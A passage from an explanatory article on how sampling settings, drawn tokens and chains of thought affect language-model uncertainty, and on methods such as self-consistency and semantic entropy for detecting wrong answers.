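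The last row uses the temperature and top-p that *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) lists as recommended for the Qwen3 models. The recommended settings also include top-k with k = 20, which has no effect on four tokens. A user who repeated the question with these settings would get "Edinburgh" 84% of the time, although the model assigns it a probability of only 64%, and would never see "Aberdeen" or "Perth".

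In the earlier 70-to-30 example, a temperature of 0.6 changes the split to 80 to 20. Sampled answers are then right 62% of the time instead of 58%, but the favoured answer comes up in 80% of runs and is right on only 70% of questions. The output frequencies are therefore not calibrated, even though the model's probabilities still are. Herbold and Lemmerich note that researchers still have a limited understanding of how sampling choices affect uncertainty estimates.

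Truncation can also hide an alternative completely. In Shkolnikov's test, the sampling settings left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In the other cases, repeated sampling would never have produced it, even where the model gave it some probability.

Developers accept this distortion because sampling from the full distribution tends to produce worse text. If the thousands of least probable tokens share 1% of the probability at each step, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one of them. Greedy decoding avoids them but often produces repetitive text, as Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2020 when they introduced top-p as an alternative.

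The proof by Finlayson and colleagues described earlier supports truncation by showing that if a model never underestimates any token's probability by much, a low cutoff removes every impossible token. But a cutoff can't correct the model's ranking of tokens. After the word "Taylor", the older model GPT-2 XL gave some implausible tokens a higher probability than some plausible ones, so any threshold that removes those implausible tokens also removes the plausible ones ranked below them.

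### Drawing from a known distribution

Some tasks call for a random choice with known odds, such as deciding where to put the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. Researchers can compare many draws with those odds. The coin and die experiments described earlier used five draws per prompt, and other experiments have used hundreds or thousands.

Renda, Hopkins and Carbin (2023), in *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?*, tested whether Meta's early LLaMA models and Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, could produce evenly distributed decimals between 0 and 1, and simple sentences from a grammar with known probabilities. The output was closer to the target distribution with larger models and with more examples in the prompt, but instruction training increased the error. On the sentences, all the models struggled to do better than distributions chosen at random.

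Newer models still fail such tests. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. Ten of the 11 failed on every distribution when asked for 1,000 numbers one at a time, in separate conversations. When asked for all 1,000 in a single reply, where a model can compensate for the numbers it has already listed, the median model passed on 7% of the distributions and the best passed on 40%.

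With 1,000 draws, the tests are strict but not unreasonable. For an event with a probability of 0.7, a model passes if the event occurs in roughly 66 to 74% of its draws. Zhao and colleagues used a temperature of 1 without top-p truncation, so distortions from those settings can't explain the failures.

The bias is already present in the model's probabilities before a digit is drawn. Gu and colleagues asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning turned off, and read the probabilities of the first token. The post-trained OLMo 3 model with 7 billion parameters gave "3" a probability of 69%, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%. The entropy calculated from the published probabilities is 1.46 bits for the post-trained model and 3.27 bits for the base model, compared with 3.32 bits for an even choice. Qwen3-8B showed the same contrast with its base model. Together with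 Renda and colleagues' result for Alpaca, this suggests that post-training causes much of the bias.

Changing the temperature, top-k or top-p did not solve the problem. Very high temperatures brought the frequencies somewhat closer to the target, but the models then often failed to give a number in the required format. This is expected because a temperature high enough to even out the ten digits also raises the probability of every other token in the vocabulary. The order of the options in the prompt also affected the models' choices. From the list "left, right, up, down, fire", they tended to pick "up", but when "up" and "down" came first, they tended to pick "left" and "right".

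Gu and colleagues also show how such a bias could do harm. They told models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability, and repeated the request 1,024 times. An attacker who knows the frequencies will attack the server that the model inspects least. If the model chose evenly, this attacker would succeed 75% of the time. The attacker's success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A manager who saw only one inspection would have no reason to suspect the bias.

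The reliable solution is to take the random number from ordinary software. Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models could convert a supplied random number into a draw from certain standard distributions. Having the model write its own random string first is less reliable. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such strings favour certain characters and proposes comparing two strings to reduce the bias.

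### The dispute over deterministic inference

Some developers want a model to give exactly the same output whenever it receives the same prompt. Greedy decoding should do this, because it involves no random draw, but in practice it often doesn't. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, as its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

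The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the logits. Servers process several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change can switch which one is more probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499, where rounding reverses their order. The rest of the text may then be completely different.

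Thinking Machines Lab regards this variation as a bug. Its engineers rewrote the computations so that the order of additions no longer depends on the number of requests. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

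There are good reasons to want reproducibility. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a model's answers, and ultimately its accuracy, can change with the number of requests and the number and version of the graphics processors. The effect was largest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the whole chain of thought. Reproducibility can also help reinforcement learning, in which one program generates the model's answers and another computes the updates. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, small numerical differences between the two programs preceded a collapse in training. Making the programs' results identical prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

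Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic output should not become the norm, because a single canonical answer hides the variability that indicates uncertainty. They distinguish three goals: bitwise determinism (identical output every time), distributional reproducibility (the same frequencies of different outputs) and semantic stability (the same meaning). They consider the last two more important for most uses, but accept bitwise determinism for debugging, regression tests and some reinforcement learning.

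In the paper's main test of robustness, models answered reworded versions of standard language tasks, and their accuracy on these was divided by their accuracy on the originals. For Claude, the ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 with one greedy answer and 0.85 to 0.91 with a majority vote of ten sampled answers. This compares one answer with ten, so it doesn't show that reproducibility itself does harm. A system can sample and still be reproducible, because it will draw the same ten answers on every run if the software fixes the starting value of its random number generator and the logits are identical each time.

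Joshi and colleagues are right that a greedy answer hides the alternatives, but the accidental variation that Thinking Machines Lab removed hides them too. The two continuations must have had nearly equal probabilities for rounding to change the Feynman text, yet someone who counted the 1,000 texts would have inferred odds of 99 to 1.

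## How a drawn token shapes the probabilities that follow

A drawn token becomes part of the context for the next step, but the text doesn't record its probability. Suppose a model gives "1932" a probability of 0.51 and "1934" a probability of 0.49 as the year a bridge opened, and the draw produces "1932". The next step starts from "The bridge opened in 1932", just as it would if the probability had been 0.99 or if someone had looked up the date. If the user then asks how old the bridge was in 2000, the model will probably give "68" a high probability, although the draw was almost as likely to produce "1934", which would have made the answer 66.

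Chat software does mark which turns came from the user and which from the model, and the network can reuse its computations on the earlier text. A model could therefore allow for the near-tie, but pretraining gives it little practice at this because human writers usually know the dates they write. That makes a date in human writing good evidence about the bridge, unlike a date drawn at random.

### A model's own output as evidence

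*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal account of this mistake, which it calls self-delusion. In its simplest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew beforehand. The model is faultless as a predictor, since it gives each box a probability of one half and, once the expert has opened one, predicts the prize with certainty.

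If the model has to choose the box itself by sampling from its prediction, it picks one at random. The same calculation then predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, even though the correct probability is still one half.

The calculation goes wrong when it reasons backwards from the choice to the location of the prize. The expert's choice depended on the location and so revealed it, but the model's choice did not. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's own action as an intervention, written do(a), which should leave its beliefs about earlier facts unchanged. With θ for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for the result (∝ means "is proportional to"), the two cases are:

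after the expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

after the model's own action: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second formula drops P(a | θ), the chance that an expert would have chosen this action if θ were true. The model can still learn from the result of its action, but not from having taken it.

In a simulation with five slot machines, the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert that the model imitates plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one of three twenty-round runs and mostly played a wrong one in the other two. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, although machine 1 was the best. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines and was mostly playing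 machine 1 by the end of all three runs.

The odds show why machine 3 remained the favorite after losing. A round without a payout should divide by three (0.75/0.25) the odds that machine 3, rather than any other given machine, is the best. But if the model also counts its own choice of machine 3 as an expert's choice, it multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1), so a losing round doubles them overall.

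For a language model, the hidden fact could be anything a writer knows or intends that the text does not reveal. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that it is tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again when the customer asks once more. The chatbot conditions on its earlier sentence as if someone who had read the menu had written it. They add that training a new model on such output would reinforce the error.

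Their remedy, counterfactual teaching, changes the training. At each step the model predicts what an expert would do, then draws its own action, which goes into the context. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the model had given to the expert's action. This teaches the model to continue well from text it drew itself, but the expert has to be present to respond to each draw. Recorded text isn't enough, because it shows only how people continued from their own words, and Ortega and colleagues left training from recordings as an open problem.

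The size of the effect depends on the rest of the context. If a user pastes the menu into the conversation, the menu already establishes the hidden fact, so treating the model's sentences as evidence changes almost nothing. The danger is greatest when the prompt contains little information, as with a bare question about an obscure date.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a related problem, predictor-policy incoherence, which can arise when the training data contain a few expert chess players and many poor ones. A bold opening might win for the experts but usually lose, because most people who try it play badly afterwards. A model that correctly predicts the usual outcome will avoid the opening, even if it could have played the rest of the game like an expert.

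### Errors that make further errors likelier

The simplest account of failure in long tasks gives every step the same chance of success, p, so that t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. The chance of an error-free run falls to one half after 69 steps if p is 99%, and after 693 steps if p is 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the chance of success per step stays constant.

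In one experiment, seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were given a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

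The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline wasn't just old errors carried forward in the total. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests long contexts cause some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

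The model had not drawn these planted errors, so the text alone could cause the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training on prediction, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. In Ortega and colleagues' terms, the hidden fact would be how reliable the record's writer was. Larger models were no less susceptible, although they completed more turns overall.

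Models that reasoned before each answer were not affected by earlier mistakes. This may be because reinforcement learning trains them on text they generated themselves and rewards the outcome, so they practice recovering from bad draws. Drawn tokens can also help directly, because a model can continue more easily from a written intermediate total than from one it has to recompute. When asked for several additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100.

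The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) measured several skills at once in the same Qwen3 models, including keeping a written counter that rose by one at each step. The counter stayed correct where the running total, which required a lookup and two-digit addition, had failed.

### Rising entropy in long texts

Drawn tokens also affect the entropy of open-ended text. If a model's probabilities were perfect, its average entropy while generating text would equal its average loss on human text. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* that the entropy was much higher. GPT-2, then a leading model, had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, but the corresponding figure for its own long texts was 61.2. These figures equal 4.6 and 5.9 bits per step. Three other models showed the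 same pattern, and the entropy increased as the text grew.

A small error at each step is enough to cause this. The network is trained to continue human text, but during generation it continues its own, which becomes less and less like the training data. Braverman and colleagues prove that even when the average error per token is low, the gap between entropy and loss grows, in the worst case, with the square root of the text's length.

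*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* repeated the measurement in 2025 on four families of base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. Over the course of a passage, their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, but the entropy of their own text rose.

Increasing model size helped little with prose. In the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the fitted trends imply that making a model ten times as large shrinks the gap by about 26% for prose and 55% for code. The paper's explanation is that any large collection of text contains many words and ideas that occur only once. A model has to give them some probability, and when it draws one, it has seen few examples of what should follow. More training data adds examples of these rare items but also introduces new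 ones. Code contains fewer of them, which is consistent with its gap shrinking faster.

Chatbots can still write long, coherent texts because developers lower the entropy in other ways. A lower temperature and instruction tuning both reduced it, but they raised the loss on human text. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the entropy was too low. The paper proves that a correction can lower the entropy without raising the loss, by making a token less probable if the text after it would have high entropy. But this correction requires a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, so it is not practical.

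What entropy indicates about uncertainty therefore depends on where in the text it is measured. High entropy near the end of a long text generated by a base model may reflect how far the text has drifted rather than how hard the next fact is.

### Resampling at every token

When a text leads to one final answer, drawn tokens tend instead to reduce the uncertainty about that answer, since each can rule out some of the alternatives. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* by restarting the text at every token. They used a version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

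For each question, the researchers had the model write a chain of thought and an answer by greedy decoding. At every position in the text, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and had the model complete the text 30 times from each. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answers. The researchers weighted these answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them, which gave a distribution over final answers at every position.

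One question required the name of an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most probable final answer until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" as the start of "Mia Sara", an actress born on 19 June 1967. Nearly all the probability then moved to Mia Sara. Continuations that began with "Robin" at this position led to very different answers. Confidence in the final answer was about 40% when measured at the first token and close to 100% at the last. The model later stated falsely that Mia Sara had appeared in the film in question, which kept the answer consistent with the earlier mistake.

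In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that gives 8.9, the correct answer. At the next decisive token, "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%, so greedy decoding chose "9", which led to 9.8, and the distribution concentrated on that answer. Sometimes the answer depended on a token that seemed unimportant. In a question about electricity use, it depended on whether an opening parenthesis or the word "by" came next.

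Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test for sudden changes in the answer distribution along the greedy text. They also estimated how likely the model would be to sample its way through the whole text without picking a token that greatly changed the distribution.

| Task | Questions with a sudden change | Average chance of avoiding a major fork |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% | 0.20 |
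| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 30% | 0.33 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 27% | 0.18 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 0.13 |
| Questions combining several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% | 0.27 |

The coin task has no sudden changes, but its figure in the last column is low because that column includes tokens that greedy decoding did not take. A fork with a probability of a few per cent is easy to miss at any one step, but the chances of taking one add up over a long text.

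The method may exaggerate the changes because the paper's formula weights each continuation by its probability, even though sampling already produces probable continuations more often. This gives extra influence to short and predictable continuations. The method is also too expensive for routinely checking answers, since it took about a million tokens, or $2, per question and about $500 for the whole study.

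Even so, the restarts showed that the final answer depended on which token was drawn at position 34. The entropy there could show only that the probability was spread over several possible tokens.

### The sum over chains of thought

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so the difference between confidence at the start and at the end can be large. The probability of an answer a to a question x is a sum over all the chains of thought c that the model could write:

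p(a | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(a | x, c)

Each term is the probability of a chain multiplied by the probability of the answer given that chain. Software that returns log-probabilities for the answer's tokens gives only the second factor, p(a | x, c), for the one chain the model drew.

Suppose a model can write only two chains of reasoning, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The first leads to the answer "12" with a probability of 0.99, and the second leads to "15" with a probability of 0.99. After each chain, the remaining 0.01 goes to the other answer. The overall probability of "12" is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598. But a program that reads the probability of the drawn answer token will find 0.99 in nearly every run, whichever answer it is. If "12" is correct, about 40% of runs end in a wrong answer, and that answer's token almost always has a probability of 0.99.

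In the same example, the entropy of the answer is 0.97 bits before the model starts reasoning, but only 0.08 bits once a chain is complete. The other 0.89 bits come from the choice of chain. This is the decomposition described earlier for ensembles, with chains in place of separately trained models.

Adding up the entropies of the chain's tokens does not recover the missing figure, because most of that entropy comes from wording and other choices that don't change the answer. A program also can't sum over all possible chains, but it can draw several and count their answers, as majority voting does.

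### Where in the chain models settle on an answer

Studies from 2026 locate the point where this narrowing happens. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off chains of thought after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of its answer. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions.

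Confidence usually rose in one jump. In 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. This boundary often came after 13 to 23% of the chain's tokens in gemma-4-26B-A4B and after 43 to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The type of model affected its position more than the type of problem did.

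The text after the boundary still contained many expressions of doubt and rechecking, but it rarely changed the answer. On AIME problems, the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in part of the chain. The model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when they altered numbers up to the boundary and removed the rest of the chain, and in 95% when they altered only numbers after it. With half of the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the model had no later text to help it correct an early alteration, whereas a late alteration left the decisive part of the chain intact.

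The sample also favours sharp jumps in confidence, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning and chains that raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The results therefore describe chains in which reasoning made a large difference.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found a similar pattern with a looser criterion, the first step at which the model, if forced to answer, gave the same answer it eventually reached. In five reasoning models, 41 to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that step. These figures are upper limits on the share written after the answer was settled, because a model can reach an answer, abandon it and return to it later.

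A confident answer partway through a chain can still change. Min and colleagues also looked at the first point in each chain where the forced answer had an average token probability above 0.95. The answer at that point was wrong in 44% of cases, and in 42% of those the model reached the correct answer by the end of its chain. Waiting for three identical answers in a row was no safer, since 64% of those answers were wrong and the complete chain would have corrected 55% of the wrong ones.

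The two results are consistent because Scalena and colleagues identified the boundary by looking back from the end of the chain. They also found that models often had one or more temporary answers before the boundary, with an average probability of 0.69. While a chain is still growing, a high probability shows that the text so far favors one answer, but later text may still favor another.

### Answer probabilities after reasoning

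If a finished reasoning chain almost determines the answer, the probability of the answer tokens should predict errors poorly. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio for the probability of the answer, where 0 is no better than random. The first two columns are for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, and the third is for a version trained to reason.

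| Test | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| Expert questions (MMMU-Pro) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |

On MathVista, accuracy rose from 63.6% without reasoning to 80.3% with the reasoning model, but the answer probability, a useful signal without reasoning, became worthless. Agreement among ten sampled answers became a better signal with reasoning on every test except pet breeds. The sum over chains predicts this, because separate samples can follow different chains.

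Welch and colleagues then followed the probability of the eventual answer through the chains on MathVista. It rose at almost the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. Confidence was higher in chains that mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers. Chain length did not cause the rise, since longer chains tended to have lower confidence.

To test whether these mentions caused the problem, they replaced every mention of the answer in the chain with a mask and recomputed the answer's probability. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions, the rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Masking the answer helped much less on MathVista, where the ratio rose from 0.115 to 0.200, compared with 0.522 without reasoning. A calculation can make its result almost certain without stating it,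 so masking the explicit mentions leaves most of the effect.

The most extreme case occurred when Qwen3-VL-8B answered the same question repeatedly in one conversation. On 200 MathVista questions, the model reasoned and answered, then was asked to reason further and answer again with all its earlier text still in the context. In the first round, the answers' probabilities varied, and some were noticeably below 1. From the second round on, the probabilities were close to 1 (log-probabilities close to zero). Welch and colleagues attribute this to the model repeating itself, not to any gain in accuracy. Asking a model to reconsider in the same conversation therefore doesn't provide an independent second opinion, and the second answer's higher probability is no reason to trust it more than the first.

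## Estimating the lost distribution by drawing many outputs

Asking the same question repeatedly gives more information about the probabilities behind the answer. In the earlier example, after one draw of "Canberra", the probability that the split was 99-to-1 rather than 51-to-49 was only 0.66. After ten in a row, it would be 0.999. Each draw has to start from the original prompt in a new conversation, because a model that can read its earlier answer tends to repeat it.

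### Voting and disagreement

The simplest use of repeated draws is the majority vote over chains of thought described earlier, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023 as self-consistency. In the example of calibrated 70-to-30 splits, a single draw is right 58% of the time, a majority vote of five draws is right 63% of the time, and a vote of very many draws approaches 70%, the accuracy of always choosing the favoured answer.

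Each answer's vote share also estimates its probability summed over all chains of thought. In the earlier example with two possible chains, "12" would get about 60% of the votes over many runs.

Self-consistency uses the votes to pick an answer and then discards them. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) used such votes to measure uncertainty. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, drew five answers to each at temperature 0.7, and computed the entropy of the five final answers. Five answers can split in only seven ways, so the score is coarse. It is 0 bits if all five agree, 0.72 if one differs, and at most 2.32, when all five differ.

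The AUROC for detecting wrong majority answers was between 0.75 and 0.80 for three of the models and 0.64 for GPT-4o, which made few errors to detect. It was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions, 0.68 on school mathematics and 0.96 on instructions such as "write a sentence without digits". The 0.96 overstates how well the method detects errors, because for those instructions the program recorded only whether each output obeyed the constraint, which was the same rule used to define an error.

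### Entropy over whole answers

Counting votes requires final answers that a program can match exactly. For free text, one alternative is to estimate the entropy over whole answers from their probabilities. This entropy is the expected surprisal of an answer, so the average surprisal of N random answers estimates it:

H(Y | x) ≈ −(1/N) [log₂ p(y⁽¹⁾ | x) + … + log₂ p(y⁽ᴺ⁾ | x)]

Here y⁽¹⁾ to y⁽ᴺ⁾ are complete answers rather than tokens. Statisticians call such an average over random draws a Monte Carlo estimate. If three sampled answers have probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, their surprisals are 2, 3 and 4 bits, and the estimate is the average, 3 bits. The estimate is right on average if the software samples from the model's own distribution, but temperature and truncation change which answers it draws. The estimate can also be far off with few samples, as the worst-case calculation by Aichberger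 and colleagues showed.

The main problem is that this entropy includes the choice of wording, and more samples would not solve that. Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, each time in different words. Six of the answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. A program that compares the strings finds ten different answers with a share of 0.1 each, which gives log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Ten different wordings of "Canberra" would also give 3.32 bits, the highest entropy ten answers can have.

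### Semantic entropy step by step

Semantic entropy is the entropy over the meanings of the sampled answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and it became widely known through Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues' 2024 *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

The program first samples several answers, usually ten, and records their probabilities. It then groups the answers by meaning, using entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". The program uses a language model to check each pair for entailment. It takes the answers in turn, compares each with the first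 member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

Next, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the total, so that the groups' probabilities sum to one. The entropy of these probabilities is the semantic entropy:

SE = −[P(C₁) log₂ P(C₁) + … + P(Cₖ) log₂ P(Cₖ)]

In the Australian example, suppose the six Canberra answers have a combined probability of 0.30, the Sydney answers 0.08 and the Melbourne answer 0.02. Dividing by the total of 0.40 gives 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, for a semantic entropy of 0.99 bits. Farquhar and colleagues instead use each answer's average log-probability per token, so that long answers don't get tiny weights. They concede that this correction has little theoretical justification, though it worked well in their preliminary tests.

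Many services do not return probabilities, so there is also a discrete version that only counts answers. It uses each group's share of the answers as its probability:

| Meaning | Answers | Share | Contribution to entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 0.52 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The unrounded contributions add up to 1.30 bits. Grouping removes the other 2.03 of the 3.32 bits, which measure the variety of wordings within the groups. This part is the sum of log₂ 6 bits for Canberra, weighted by 0.6, and log₂ 3 bits for Sydney, weighted by 0.3.

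### Grouping errors

The result depends on which answers are treated as having the same meaning. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service. Some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. The paper prints three answers, two with the date and one with the year. Their count-only entropy is 0.92 bits, even though they don't conflict.

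The opposite error is to group answers that mean different things, which hides real disagreement. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) needed a grouping method that worked in many languages, so it used a model that turns each answer into a list of numbers. It grouped answers whose lists had a similarity above 0.75, a threshold based on evaluation by native speakers. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ by only one word, so a similarity threshold might group them together. If it merged all ten answers in the example, the entropy would fall from 1.30 bits to zero.

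Comparing each answer only with the first member of a group also assumes that if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. A model's judgements may not follow this rule, and if they don't, the order of the answers can change the groups. Farquhar and colleagues tested several judges and chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

### The 2024 experiments

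Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, questions typed into Google and simple mathematical word problems. They gave 400 test questions from each of the five datasets to six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered in one sentence. They did not see the reference passages that some datasets supply, because they made too few errors to study when they had the passages.

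For each question, the researchers drew ten answers at temperature 1, with top-p and top-k truncation, to compute the entropy. They drew another at temperature 0.1 and graded it as the model's best answer. The average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset was:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy over wordings, length-normalised | 0.691 |
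| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the count-only version did about as well. The classifier did even worse when it was trained on questions from a different dataset, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

### Longer answers

A paragraph contains many claims, and two paragraphs rarely agree on all of them, so grouping whole paragraphs by meaning would put almost every one in its own group. Sampling each sentence again doesn't work either, because one version may describe a person's family and another their profession. The model would then appear uncertain about the facts when only their order had changed.

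Farquhar and colleagues therefore broke the text into single claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, extracted 150 claims and labelled each true or false by hand. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the count-only entropy of these answers together with the original claim. They averaged this entropy over a claim's questions to get its uncertainty score.

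This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also did better than a more elaborate version of that question, except that the elaborate version was slightly more accurate once the 20% most doubtful claims were set aside. The sample is small, and the procedure takes a lot of computation because every claim needs its own questions, answers and comparisons. The later study by Fan and colleagues, described earlier, supports the general approach because agreement among five sampled texts detected false claims much better than perplexity did.

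### Rankings in 2026

Newer comparisons do not reproduce the large lead that semantic entropy had in 2024. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using the same answers for every method. Methods that needed repeated draws used the same five samples per question, drawn at temperature 1 with top-p of 0.9. The table shows the average AUROC on question answering for some of the methods.

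| Method | Llama 3.1, 8B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen3, 8B | Qwen3, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Support from the other samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Shared words among samples | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

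Semantic entropy ranked last on every model in this selection, behind methods that need only one answer. The setting differs from the 2024 one in ways that may matter. It used five samples instead of ten, and the average includes multiple-choice questions, questions about a supplied text, and TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions.

Semantic entropy scored between 0.51 and 0.62 on mathematics. The answers contained chains of thought, which rarely entail each other in full even if they reach the same number. Grouping whole texts would therefore give both right and wrong answers high entropy. Extracting the final number first, as Arana and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

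Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) found better results for sampling in *The Origins of Stochasticity*. They compared 16 methods on models that answered without reasoning, and two measures of agreement, Deg and EigV, ranked first overall. Both score how much each pair of answers agrees on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. Deg measures the average agreement between answers. EigV treats the answers as a network whose links are these scores, and computes a continuous count of the groups. This count equals the number of groups when they are cleanly separated, as in the Australian example, where it is 3, but it can fall between whole numbers when some answers partially agree.

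The probability of a single answer came next in the overall ranking. On trivia questions, however, its position relative to the sampling methods depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Probability of one answer | Semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

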